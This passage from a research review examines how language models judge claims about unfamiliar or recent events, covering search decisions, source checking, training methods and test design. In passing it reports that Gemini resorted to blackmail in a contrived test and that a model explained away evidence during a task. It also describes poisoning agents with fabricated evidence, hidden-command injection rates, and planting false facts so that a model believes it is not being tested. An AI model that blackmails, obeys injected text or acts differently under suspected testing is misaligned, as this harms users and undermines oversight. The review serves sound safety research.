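A model can also be fooled rarely because it rejects real things along with fabricated ones. GPT-5.4-mini fell for only 0.8% of Chen and colleagues' fabricated results, nearly as few as Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in a smaller follow-up test, where accepting a recommendation meant installing an add-on for an AI agent, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases where nobody had tampered with the results.

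### When memory and retrieved text disagree

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict: between a model's memory and the text in front of it, between two texts, and within the memory itself. Experiments on the first kind have given very different results. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept to their memory 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues (2024) supplied fluent text written to support the false answer, models followed the text 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) proposes that the results differ because the evidence differed in quality.

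Fluency is poor evidence of truth, because anyone can write a coherent false article, and an AI can write thousands. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) notes that existing methods for resolving conflicts between a text and a model's memory remain biased towards one or the other. Either bias is sometimes wrong. A model should trust a good recent source over its memory on Bulgaria's currency, because a country's currency can change. But if the same source says Bulgaria joined the EU in 1997 instead of 2007, the model should suspect a mistake, because the date of a past event doesn't change.

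A model can also track where a claim came from without deciding whether it is true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, studied how to stop models from doing this in order to build better safety tests, which might, for example, require a model to believe that nobody is testing it. They put a false fact between special markers in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked questions that depended on it. They counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the fact without citing the prompt.

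The original model did this 9% of the time. After further training on documents about 10,000 other false facts, with each document's fact included in the prompt, the rate was 86%. In a smaller trial, the original model went along with 30% of the false facts, but it left out the source for only 8% of them. Wording such as "according to the information provided" at least tells users where a claim came from, so they can check it. The specially trained model sometimes invented supporting detail, and in one example it dismissed the true account as outdated.

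Events dated after the model's cutoff were an exception. The specially trained model kept attributing these to the prompt more often than other facts, according to the researchers because it had no memory of them. This is somewhat reassuring for reports of recent events, but the main results come from a model with only 8 billion parameters. Naming a source also helps little if an agent acts on the claim before anyone reads the answer.

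### Checking sources in proportion to the stakes

A model can start by tracing a claim to its origin. When NPR asked ChatGPT about the Taiwanese petition in a test, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. For the story about Ukrainian soldiers, the obvious check was whether Le Point had published it. Tracing works less well when the origin is anonymous, or when reputable outlets don't disclose that they are relying on each other.

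How much confirmation a model needs depends on what it will do with the claim. If wrongly accepting the claim costs A and wrongly rejecting it costs R, the model should act on it when the chance that it is true exceeds

A / (A + R)

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for acceptance is 50%, which two independent outlets from the table just reach. If wrong acceptance is 99 times as bad, as it might be before an irreversible payment, the threshold is 99% and the model needs four outlets. When the model only has to answer a question, it can often describe who reports the claim and how good the evidence is, without accepting or rejecting it.

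Vetted sources help a lot when they cover the claim. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes researchers who gave models summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best macro-F1 score was 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries. But such summaries nearly give the model the answer, and a new event has no fact check yet.

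A general warning can help a model tell true claims from false ones without a fact check, but it can also make the model doubt true claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini rated 240 false and 40 true claims about events after its cutoff on a seven-point scale. Some versions of the prompt described common persuasion tactics, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. When the description came with a reminder that using such tactics doesn't make a claim false, the gap between the model's ratings of true and false claims grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points, and its belief in true claims rose. Without the reminder, the same description lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's belief in true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and did not lower its belief in false ones.

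Telling an agent to be careful also doesn't guarantee that it will abandon a false claim. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested ten agents and found that warnings made them check more, but agents that had already adopted a false claim still often failed to recover. In Zhu and colleagues' study, models consistently classed the documents as misleading when checking them separately, yet the research agents could still adopt the documents' conclusions. Similarly, Anthropic found that copies of Mythos 5 recognised evidence in isolation that the model had explained away during a task. A developer could therefore have a separate model judge an important source before the agent relies on it.

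A model should also treat retrieved text as evidence and never as instructions. If a web page contains a command to recommend a product, the model can learn something about the page from the command but has no reason to obey it. Models seem to have become good at this. Hidden commands succeeded in only 0.3% of Chen and colleagues' cases, and the same hidden text rewritten as factual claims succeeded in 2.4%. But pages that openly cite one another succeeded in 37.2%, so ignoring commands gives little protection against false evidence.

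### What is true and what the model may do

Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that it should give refunds without a receipt because most large retailers now do. Even if ten independent news outlets confirmed this about the retailers, their reports wouldn't show that this shop's manager has approved such refunds, and the chatbot would still need that approval.

Other retailers may also have fraud checks or budgets for losses that this shop lacks. Their practice still makes it more likely that the manager would agree, which gives the chatbot a reason to ask.

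Custom sometimes creates permission, when the people entitled to give that permission accept the custom. A courier can walk up to a front door without asking because householders generally accept this, and any householder can withdraw the permission with a sign on the gate. Likewise, if a manager tells the chatbot to follow industry practice, the practice counts because the manager adopted it.

A real change in the law can alter what a user may do. If a new law lets pharmacists prescribe a certain drug, a model advising a pharmacist should rely on that law once it has checked the official text. The law doesn't remove limits the model's developer has set. If someone claims the developer has lifted one of those limits, the model should expect to find the change in the developer's own instructions, since a developer has little reason to announce it through a stranger or a web page.

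If a model keeps the two questions apart, it can often refuse an unauthorised action without working out whether the story behind it is true. This helps less when the permission itself depends on a fact. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, the Claude models had permission to attack because everyone believed the targets were simulated. In such cases, the model has to check the fact as carefully as the possible harm requires, even when the person who stated it was entitled to give the order.

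## How can the behaviour be trained?

The easiest way to change how a model treats unfamiliar things is to tell it what to do. Training takes more work, but it can change habits that instructions don't.

### Written instructions

Chatbot companies start every conversation with a *system prompt*, a text that users normally don't see. In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the version of 9 November gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff, and software fills in the current date. Anthropic tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. If a user asks who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, warn that it may be outdated and point to web search. It should neither confirm nor deny events after May 2026 that it can't check.

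A model that followed this last instruction would not have denied the capture of Maduro.

Anthropic also used the prompt to tell Claude about one event from after the cutoff and to instruct it not to deny that the event happened. In June 2026 the company suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. This approach works for news the company knows its customers will ask about, but nobody can add every election and local by-law to the prompt.

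Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a rule that Claude should say when it can't verify a name, figure or web address, and say that it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one. The rule covers obscure things as well as recent ones.

The Opus 5 prompt is stricter when an error could injure someone. If a person says that an over-the-counter medicine is for a child, Claude should search for the product's label. If it can't search or can't find the label, it must not give a dose from memory, however sure it is. This fits the expected-cost rule for searching, because a wrong dose could do great harm. It also avoids relying on the model's confidence, which could be misplaced if the label has changed.

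Anthropic's published prompts are incomplete. According to Claude's account of its instructions, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the guidelines for web search are in separate blocks that Anthropic doesn't publish. Other companies have disclosed less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that xAI published its prompts, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not. OpenAI does seem to give its model the date. When Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's developer interface, without providing it, the model answered correctly.

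Google leaves some of this to the developers who build on its models. The third-party site Tabbit reproduces lines that Google suggests adding to prompts for Gemini 3 Flash. The lines give the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025 and the current year as 2026, and tell the model to use the current date when it writes search queries. Otherwise, a model that assumes it is still 2025 might search for that year's officeholders and get outdated names.

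Instructions only partly override what a model has already learned. Gemini sometimes doubted the date even when the prompt stated it, and two OpenAI models given the same instructions searched at very different rates.

### Showing the right answer

In June 2026 Google DeepMind published experiments on what causes Gemini's date confusion. They focused on *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses after its initial training on text. Google DeepMind had already found that versions of Gemini with no training beyond SFT behaved much like the finished products on safety tests, so the SFT examples were a likely source of the confusion.

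The researchers had found that deleting the examples that show the unwanted behaviour works surprisingly poorly, and they wanted to know why.

One test of date confusion used 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026. Another model marked a response as confused if the reasoning or answer expressed doubt that the year was 2026. Gemini 3 Flash showed date confusion after Google's usual supervised fine-tuning, but Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not show it after its own.

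The researchers then took a Gemini 3 Flash base model that had not yet had any SFT and trained copies of it on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training set, but with different answers. The copy trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date, while the copy trained on the Olmo set's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written, didn't. Copies trained on answers from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, also tended to behave like the models that wrote their training answers.

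All the copies had the same initial training, so that training alone can't explain the trait. Google's choice of SFT prompts wasn't necessary, because the trait also appeared with Olmo's prompts. The trait depended on the answers. When the researchers mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini's answers.

They next looked at 734 prompts, about 7% of the total, where at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. They changed the answers to these prompts separately from the rest.

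| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo set's | Present |
| Olmo set's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini's | Still present |
| None, prompts deleted | Olmo set's | Still absent |

A model trained on Gemini's answers picked up Gemini's tendency to doubt dates. Deleting the date prompts from the training data had almost no effect, because the model still learned the tendency from Gemini's other answers. Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts removed it.

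Google DeepMind isn't sure how this happens. The model may infer what sort of assistant would write all these answers, and doubting the date may be part of that character. Or the remaining answers may contain milder forms of the behaviour that the filter missed. Either way, deletion leaves the model without guidance about dates, so it generalises from everything else. Training on good answers about dates provides that guidance.

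The researchers found the same pattern in a contrived test of whether Gemini would resort to blackmail. The important prompts this time were 540 that involved role-play, and again replacing the answers worked but deleting the prompts didn't. Not every trait spreads this way, though. Gemini's tendency to express negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong hardly depended on the teacher.

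In 2,327 of the prompts, at least one answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Changing the answers to those prompts affected date confusion no more than changing the answers to a similar number of randomly chosen prompts. A general suspicion of being tested therefore seems to matter less to Gemini's doubts about the date than examples that deal with dates.

A developer whose model dismisses real news as satire should add training examples in which a model reads such news and accepts it, instead of only removing the bad responses. Google DeepMind suggests that once one model has the right behaviour, perhaps through reinforcement learning, later models can learn it from that model's answers.

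This was an informal update, and the researchers swapped the answers for only one student model. Summarising a document without doubting its date is also easier than judging whether it is genuine. A model trained only on authentic documents from 2026 might accept a forged one just as readily.

### Turning an instruction into a habit

A developer can also use an instruction to produce the examples. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up by the same team, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote exemplary answers with a description of the desired trait in its system prompt. The researchers then removed the description and trained Gemini 3 Flash on the chats, so that Flash learned to behave that way without the instruction. They also trained some versions on made-up blog posts, emails and research papers that described Gemini as having the traits.

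The chats improved behaviour on all four of the team's safety tests, which differed from the training examples. In one test, the model played a therapist to a simulated client with delusions. The documents helped on most of the tests, and general ability changed little.

The model learned from the documents to list the desired traits before it learned to act on them. A model trained on documents about knowledge cutoffs might likewise explain correctly what a cutoff is and then deny that the next surprising event happened.

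The team didn't try the method on date confusion, but it would be easy to adapt. A teacher model could receive Anthropic's instruction about events it can't check, together with questions about events after the cutoff. The student would then train on the teacher's answers with the instruction removed.

Such training can easily make a model overuse the behaviour. When the researchers tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of vague requests, it began asking even about "What is 1+1?". Each training example was reasonable by itself, but all of them showed a vague request followed by a question, so the model could fit the data by always asking.

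To catch such patterns before training, the team had a language model read batches of examples and list recurring features. They kept the features that turned up in more than one batch, and a model counted how often each occurred in a larger sample. In one dataset, many answers opened by validating the user's feelings. After the team removed those answers and retrained the model, the share of its answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but its score on the delusion test barely changed. A model can pick up a habit from its training data that doesn't show in its test results.

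The example chats also contained no tool calls, and some of the trained models became worse at using tools. Mixing in ordinary training examples helped to prevent this. The same effect would be a serious flaw in a dataset meant to teach a model to search.

### Rewarding the decision to search

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, so nobody has to write the ideal response. Self-RAG, an influential precursor for search from 2024, taught a model to retrieve text when needed and to criticise what it found. In 2025, Search-R1 used RL to train a model to search as it reasoned, rewarding it only for a correct final answer.

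That reward doesn't penalize searching. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a Search-R1 model with 7 billion parameters and found that it searched on every question, including the roughly 28% it could have answered from memory.

A simple correction is to charge for each search. Lin and colleagues tried the reward

1 − 0.05 × (number of searches) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

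This penalty is mild, since one search is still worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 53%. But the model learned to search too little, and often relied on memory that was wrong.

AdaSearch avoids the penalty by training the decision to search separately. In the first stage, the model practises answering each question both from memory and with search, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that scored above their average.

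Before the second stage, the model answers every training question K times from memory. Its solve rate is

p = (number of correct answers) / K

A question is labelled "yes" if p is at least 0.5, meaning that the model can answer it from memory, and "no" otherwise. The model is then trained to reason about whether it can answer from memory, and gets a reward of 1 when its conclusion matches the label. In use, it makes this judgement first, then either answers from memory or searches.

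Lin and colleagues score the decisions with an F1 measure,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of skipped searches for which the memory answer was right, and R is the share of questions answerable from memory on which the model skipped the search. A model that always searches scores zero. The table shows averages over seven sets of questions for a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. IKEA is an earlier method that gives a bonus for correct answers with few searches and a smaller one for searching on questions the model gets wrong.

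| Training | Correct answers | Searches per question | F1 of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 1.64 | 0.1 |
| Penalty for each search | 33.2% | 0.77 | 47.3 |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 0.88 | 47.7 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 1.08 | 54.0 |

AdaSearch made about a third fewer searches than Search-R1 and lost about two percentage points of accuracy. With a Llama model of the same size, it raised F1 from 2.1 to 60.6 and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. Its advantage over IKEA is mainly in deciding when to search. When the researchers repeated the Qwen test with some randomness in the responses, the two methods were almost equally accurate (35.2% and 35.0%), but AdaSearch still had a higher F1.

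AdaSearch's decisions are still not very good. When it chose to rely on memory, it was right only 45% of the time with Qwen and 53% with Llama, although the strict marking may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. Raising the threshold for relying on memory from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Qwen's figure to 56% but led to slightly more searching. A developer could adjust the threshold to the stakes, setting it higher for medical questions than for trivia.

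The second stage could use fine-tuning instead of RL. A version fine-tuned to output only "yes" or "no" had lower F1 scores than the RL version, at 51.1 for Qwen and 55.6 for Llama. But it wasn't trained to reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to RL.

AdaSearch trained a model on questions with fixed answers and had it search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. This can teach a model which subjects it remembers well, but not which remembered facts may have changed since its training cutoff. For example, if a model with a 2024 cutoff said that Bulgaria's currency was the lev, its answer would be marked correct under any answer key written before 2026, when Bulgaria adopted the euro.

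### Rewarding what the model does with the evidence

AdaSearch addresses whether to search, but a search may find nothing useful. *KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) trains a model to take a different action for each combination of reliable or unreliable memory and sufficient or insufficient evidence. Memory counts as reliable if at least 60% of the model's answers without search are correct, and evidence counts as sufficient if a score for the quality of the retrieved text reaches 0.5.

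| | Evidence sufficient | Evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Memory reliable | Combine the two | Rely on memory |
| Memory unreliable | Rely on the evidence | Decline to answer |

The reward for each training attempt has four parts. The model earns points for the correctness of its final answer, for valid use of the search tool and for taking the action that the table prescribes. It loses points if it declines to answer in any of the three cases where it could have.

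An earlier method, KbPO, used these cases and this kind of reward. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn slowly from such a reward, because a low score shows that an attempt went wrong but not how the model should have reasoned. KbSD therefore adds a teacher, which is the same model with a hint in front of the question. The hint states how reliable the model's memory is, how good the evidence is and which action is right. The student, which is the same model without the hint, learns to match the teacher's reasoning token by token. Like Google DeepMind's team, the researchers use extra instructions to produce good examples and then train without the instructions.

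The student can learn from the teacher in two ways. It can imitate the teacher's complete responses, which exposes it to their full variety. It can also write its own responses and learn to avoid tokens to which the teacher assigns a low probability, which narrows it to the teacher's most typical reasoning. KbSD uses imitation for declining, since there are many good ways to decline, and the second method for combining memory with evidence. It mixes both methods for the other two cases.

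The main measure is an *unreliability rate*,

1 − (F1 + refusal rate)

where F1 here measures how well the answers match the correct ones. On average over nine sets of questions, the rate for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was 72% with Search-R1, 64% with KbPO and 48% with KbSD. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the rates were 69%, 58% and 41%.

Every refusal, justified or not, improves a model's score on this measure, so a model that declined everything would have a perfect rate of zero. Part of KbSD's gain could therefore come from declining more often. Feng and colleagues report that it declined mostly on the harder sets and kept competitive accuracy on the two sets related to its training data, which suggests that it wasn't declining at random.

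On five of the sets, removing the teacher raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average rate from 46% to 62%. Using imitation for all four cases raised it only to 49%, so most of the benefit came from having a teacher rather than from adapting the method to each case.

The way the researchers chose training questions has a drawback for outdated facts. They asked the model each question repeatedly and measured how similar its answers were. Among the questions it didn't know, they kept those on which its answers varied, to make the boundary between known and unknown clearer. This discards questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A fact that changed after the model's training cutoff produces that kind of error, so the filter removes the cases in which the model's confidence is most misleading.

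### A training set for judging precedent

Search-R1, AdaSearch and KbSD are all built around factual questions with known answers. None rewards a model for correctly judging whether a case has a precedent.

Lin and colleagues came closest to testing this behaviour when they gave AdaSearch questions that nobody can answer. They counted a response as correct if the model decided to search. AdaSearch got 100%, but Search-R1, which nearly always searches, got 98.5%. The test didn't measure what the models concluded after the search failed.

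KbSD rewards a model for declining after a failed search. In one example, the question describes a conductor and an opera performance so confusingly that the answer key marks it as invalid. After four searches, the model replied that it didn't know and earned a partial reward. It would have deserved the same reward if the performance had been real and the search had missed it. A doctor with an unfamiliar case needs to know whether a failed search more likely means that there is nothing to find or that the search missed it.

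A training set for this judgement could combine real events from after the model's cutoff, obscure real cases from before it, and invented cases. The model would have a search tool, and the developer would control which documents the tool can find.

| Case | What the search finds | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Real event after the cutoff | Reports from several sources | Accept the event and use the reports |
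| Obscure real case | A relevant document | Check that it matches, then follow it |
| Obscure real case, document withheld | Nothing | Describe the search and estimate the chance of a precedent |
| Invented case | Nothing | Describe the search and estimate the chance of a precedent |

The last two rows call for the same response because the model can't tell them apart by searching. The developer knows which is which, however, and can reward a good estimate. Let q be the chance the model gives that a precedent exists, and let y be 1 if one does and 0 if not. A suitable reward is

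1 − (q − y)²

Suppose that a precedent exists in 64% of the cases where a search finds nothing. A model that always answers "64%" in these cases earns an average reward of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for always answering "0%" and 0.64 for always answering "100%". Under this formula, no answer earns more on average than the true chance. The developer would also need to reward what the model does next, since a model could give a sensible estimate and then act recklessly.

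Unprecedented cases are harder to collect, but history contains many, and a developer can recreate them by limiting the search tool to documents from before a certain date. For example, a question about a human patient with H5N5 has no precedent if the limit is just before doctors reported the first human case, but it has one if the limit is a month later. Because the question is worded identically each time, the model can get both right only by searching. This works only if the model's own training data ends before the report.

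Training can teach a model an easier way to earn the reward, such as relying on date words. If only the questions about recent events contain "2026" or "latest", the model can learn to search when it sees those words, much as some commercial products seem to. The developer should remove such words from many of the recent cases and add them to questions about stable facts, such as "What is the latest count of planets in the solar system?"

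Odd names can also reveal which cases are invented. In one of the Bielik studies, a classifier that used only spelling could often distinguish invented Polish names from real ones. Cases built from parts of real ones can still have odd names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Before training, the developer can run a simple classifier on the wording alone and rewrite the invented cases until the classifier does no better than chance at telling them from real ones.

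Search results can also reveal which cases are invented. If they are empty only for invented cases, the model will learn that an empty search means that something isn't real. Withholding documents for some real cases prevents this. Similarly, if every report in the training set is true, the model will learn to treat everything it finds as true, so some invented cases need false articles to support them. The set also needs plenty of ordinary questions that the model should answer from memory, or it may start searching unnecessarily, even for simple arithmetic.

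The model will also learn to expect the mix of real and invented cases it sees in training. If half of the unfamiliar cases in training are invented but only 2% of those that users bring are, the model will start from even odds that a case is real when it should start from 49 to 1, and it would doubt many real events. The developer could match the mix to real use, or vary it and tell the model who is likely to be asking.

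Such a set would also become less useful over time. A model that trains repeatedly on an event may memorise it, and the event will probably fall before the next model's cutoff. The developer would need new events for each new model, and new invented cases to match them.

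## How can the behaviour be tested?

Suppose a tester asks a model about the first human case of H5N5 bird flu and gets a wrong answer. The model may have trained on a report of the case without retaining it, or it may never have encountered one. It may have searched and found nothing, or guessed without searching. To tell these explanations apart, the tester needs proof of what is missing from the training data and what has been documented in the world. The test also has to score what the model did, such as whether it searched, and not just its answer.

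### Events after the cutoff

The simplest way to find something absent from a model's training data is to choose an event that happened after its knowledge cutoff, though a model may not have a single cutoff.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They removed questions that a model could answer without having read the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. Another model scored each answer from 0 (no overlap with the right answer) to 2 (full agreement), and an algorithm looked for dates at which the scores suddenly fell. It found two such dates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

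| Date of the events | Average score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's initial training data may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a limited amount of newer text. That may be right, but at least a dozen models from nine companies have their first drop in the same month, and nine companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting data at the same time. From that month on, the questions may be harder, or a source of web text that the companies share may contain less material.

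A developer's stated cutoff doesn't settle whether an event is in a model's training data. OpenAI gives July 2024 for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, but the scores drop in September 2023, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. The leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues keep for *LLMLagBench* lists a stated cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, but the model's average score fell from 1.50 for events in December 2024 to 0.62 for February 2025, 0.46 for April and zero for June. An event from that spring may or may not be in its training data.

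To be sure that an event is new to the model, a tester should use one from after the model's release. This works best for models with published weights, because a company can update a model that it runs on its own servers. The tester should also expect some right answers by luck. One model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9%) about events after its cutoff, which Pęzik and colleagues attribute to guessing and scoring errors.

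### Training data that a tester can inspect

A few developers publish their training data, so a tester can search it. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine for doing this. The engine sorts every position in a text collection alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts all copies of a phrase next to one another. It can count how often a phrase occurs in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 20 milliseconds on average. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to match a model's answers against all the training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The data contains 3.2 billion documents, including the examples from the model's later training, and tracing an answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

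An exact match proves that a phrase was in the training data, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that a fact was absent. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace was far worse than a rival method at finding the source of longer passages, because every new name interrupted the match. A paraphrase or translation would probably hide a fact in the same way, so a tester should search for short, distinctive pieces, such as a person's name in several spellings and languages, and read the documents that turn up.

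A model trained only on old text can be tested on many such situations at once. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The structure of DNA and the passenger jet should both be new to it, though both are now thoroughly documented. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on web text. If Talkie denies that people have landed on the Moon and the twin doesn't, the difference probably comes from the training text.

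Even with Talkie, it is hard to guarantee that the training data contains no modern facts. An earlier version correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his New Deal laws. The current version has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues also found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserted modern facts. The chat version of Talkie was also exposed to modern influence during training, because Claude models judged its answers and took part in its training conversations.

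Researchers can check whether later text has leaked into a model's training data by measuring how badly the model predicts text from after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that Talkie needs 41% more bits to encode each byte of later text than of earlier text. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff, is 42%. These figures are averages and can be high even when particular facts have leaked, so a tester still has to check each test item.

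Talkie is also a poor stand-in for a current agent. After seeing example programs, it could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples, so it is unlikely to show how a frontier model decides when to search. A different test is possible with ChronoGPT, a series mentioned in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) that has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. A tester can put the same question to the versions from just before and just after an event, so that only the training text differs.

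Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 2015 would be much easier, but it doesn't work reliably. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes Twitter from the standpoint of 2015 but mentions Elon Musk's later purchase. Models leaked more later facts when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009" than when told to use only information from before that date. Special training cut the leaks by about 42 and 38 percentage points in two Qwen models. But a model that withholds a fact still has it, and the fact may affect whether the model searches.

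### Invented worlds

Testers can use invented events, which can't be in the model's training data. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 fictional events dated 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a football World Cup. The researchers took the structure of real events from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had language models fill in new details. People then checked the results for errors, such as a typhoon's wind speed not matching its severity or two disasters striking the same place at the same time, and edited about 35% of the entries. The work took about 350 hours.

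Earlier researchers often altered existing facts instead, for instance by moving the United Kingdom to Oceania. A model then has to reconcile the change with everything else it has learned, such as British teams playing in European football, whereas a fictional typhoon in 2032 contradicts much less of what it has learned.

Some of the questions ask for a single fact, and others require linking about three facts. A third group asks about the likely consequences of an event. Another 258 questions have no answer in the material, because they concern other events or tiny details such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. The model should abstain from answering those.

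Zheng and colleagues gave 542 of the invented facts to three small models. The best methods that put facts in the prompt averaged 54% to 63% accuracy, depending on the model. Their own method, which trains the model on made-up news articles and on good and bad answers, averaged 65% to 79%. Methods that looked facts up in a structured database did far worse. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 17% with them and abstained on 73% of the questions.

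The paper gives two accounts of that failure. According to one passage, the model abstained even when the relevant facts were present, and according to another, the methods often failed to retrieve them. A model that ignores good evidence needs a different remedy from one with a bad search tool, so a test should record what every search returned.

Learning the new facts also affected how often the models abstained correctly on the 258 unanswerable questions.

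| Model | Before training | After training on the events alone | With ordinary examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 69% | 83% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77% | 63% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67% | 72% | 75% |

Two of the three models became more likely to make up answers about things close to what they had just learned. A test that covers only the new facts would miss this.

### The date a model assumes

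A tester who invents a world controls both records, but the model also has to treat the events as having happened. Whether it does depends partly on what year it assumes it is.

van Adrichem and colleagues asked models for the current year directly, as well as measuring it through verb tense. Before supervised fine-tuning, two versions of OLMo 2 gave scattered answers. After it, both gave 2023, the last year of their training data. The year came largely from the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers added 200 years to the dates in those examples, the model's answer moved by 200 years too.

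A model that isn't told the date will probably assume a year near the end of its training, and may treat anything later as the future. Putting the date in the prompt helps with some models more than others. Across 351 target years, Qwen3.5 27B always answered with the year stated in its prompt, while Gemma 3 27B did so only 30% of the time. A tester should state the date and then check, in a separate conversation, that the model repeats it correctly.

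An unexpected date can also make a model suspect a test, as it did with Claude Mythos 5, and a question about the 2034 World Cup may look even more contrived. The tester can't move that tournament to the present, because it would contradict a real one. Smaller inventions, such as a village by-law or a company's refund rule, can have today's date without contradicting anything the model has learned.

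### How test items go bad

Test items go out of date as new models appear, just as training examples do. The questions in *LLMLagBench* stop in October 2025, so none is new to Claude Opus 5, whose cutoff is May 2026. Invented events also go out of date once they are published, but Zheng and colleagues can renew theirs by changing the dates and reshuffling details such as places and winners.

Invented names can also be recognisable as invented, as in the Bielik studies. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that a name missing from a text collection may still be real.

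To test unprecedented cases, a tester can choose a well-documented first case of something and limit the model's search tool to documents from before it, as in the training set proposed earlier. The test then shows how the model behaves when it can't find a precedent, and the result holds even if an earlier case went unrecorded.

### A complete test

A complete test would match its items so that the four kinds of situation differ as little as possible in subject and wording. In the following set, a hospital asks how to house and treat a patient with bird flu. The model's training data has to end before November 2025, when doctors reported the first human case of H5N5.

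| Case | Patient's infection | What the search tool can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | H5N1 | Everything |
| New to the model | H5N5 | Everything, including the report of the first case |
| Unprecedented | H5N5 | Only documents from before that report |
| Outdated | H5N1, but the recommended drug has changed since the cutoff (an invented change) | Everything, plus a notice of the change |

The last row uses an outdated fact rather than a fictional one because a model can reject something fictional, such as a dragon, without searching. A hundred such sets from different fields would give 400 items.

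Each item comes in eight versions: with and without a search tool, with and without a person to ask, and with and without time words such as "latest". That makes 3,200 conversations, all with the same stated date. For a quarter of the items that are new to the model, the tester removes the relevant document and gives the information to the person instead, because in real life some precedents exist only in someone's memory.

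Five measures cover the main errors:

- *Needless search* is the share of familiar items on which the model searches, although it answers them correctly without a search tool.
- *Missed search* is the share of all other items on which the model doesn't search.
- A *false claim of being unprecedented* occurs when the model states that no earlier case exists and one does. "I found no earlier case" doesn't count if it is true.
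- A *false claim of precedent* occurs when the model relies on an earlier case that doesn't exist or no longer applies.
- *Harm from acting* compares the loss from the model's action with the loss from the best action available, averaged over n items:

average harm = (1/n) × Σ [loss(action taken) − loss(best action)]

The tester can count needless and missed questions to the person in the same way as searches.

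The results below are invented only to show how the measures work together. They are for the version with a search tool, no person to ask and no time words. Every item has a safe, useful action, such as isolating the patient. The penalty for a harmful action is 20 points higher than for the best action, and the penalty for a refusal or needless delay is 1 point higher. Model A mostly relies on memory, model B searches for nearly everything, and model C refuses every request.

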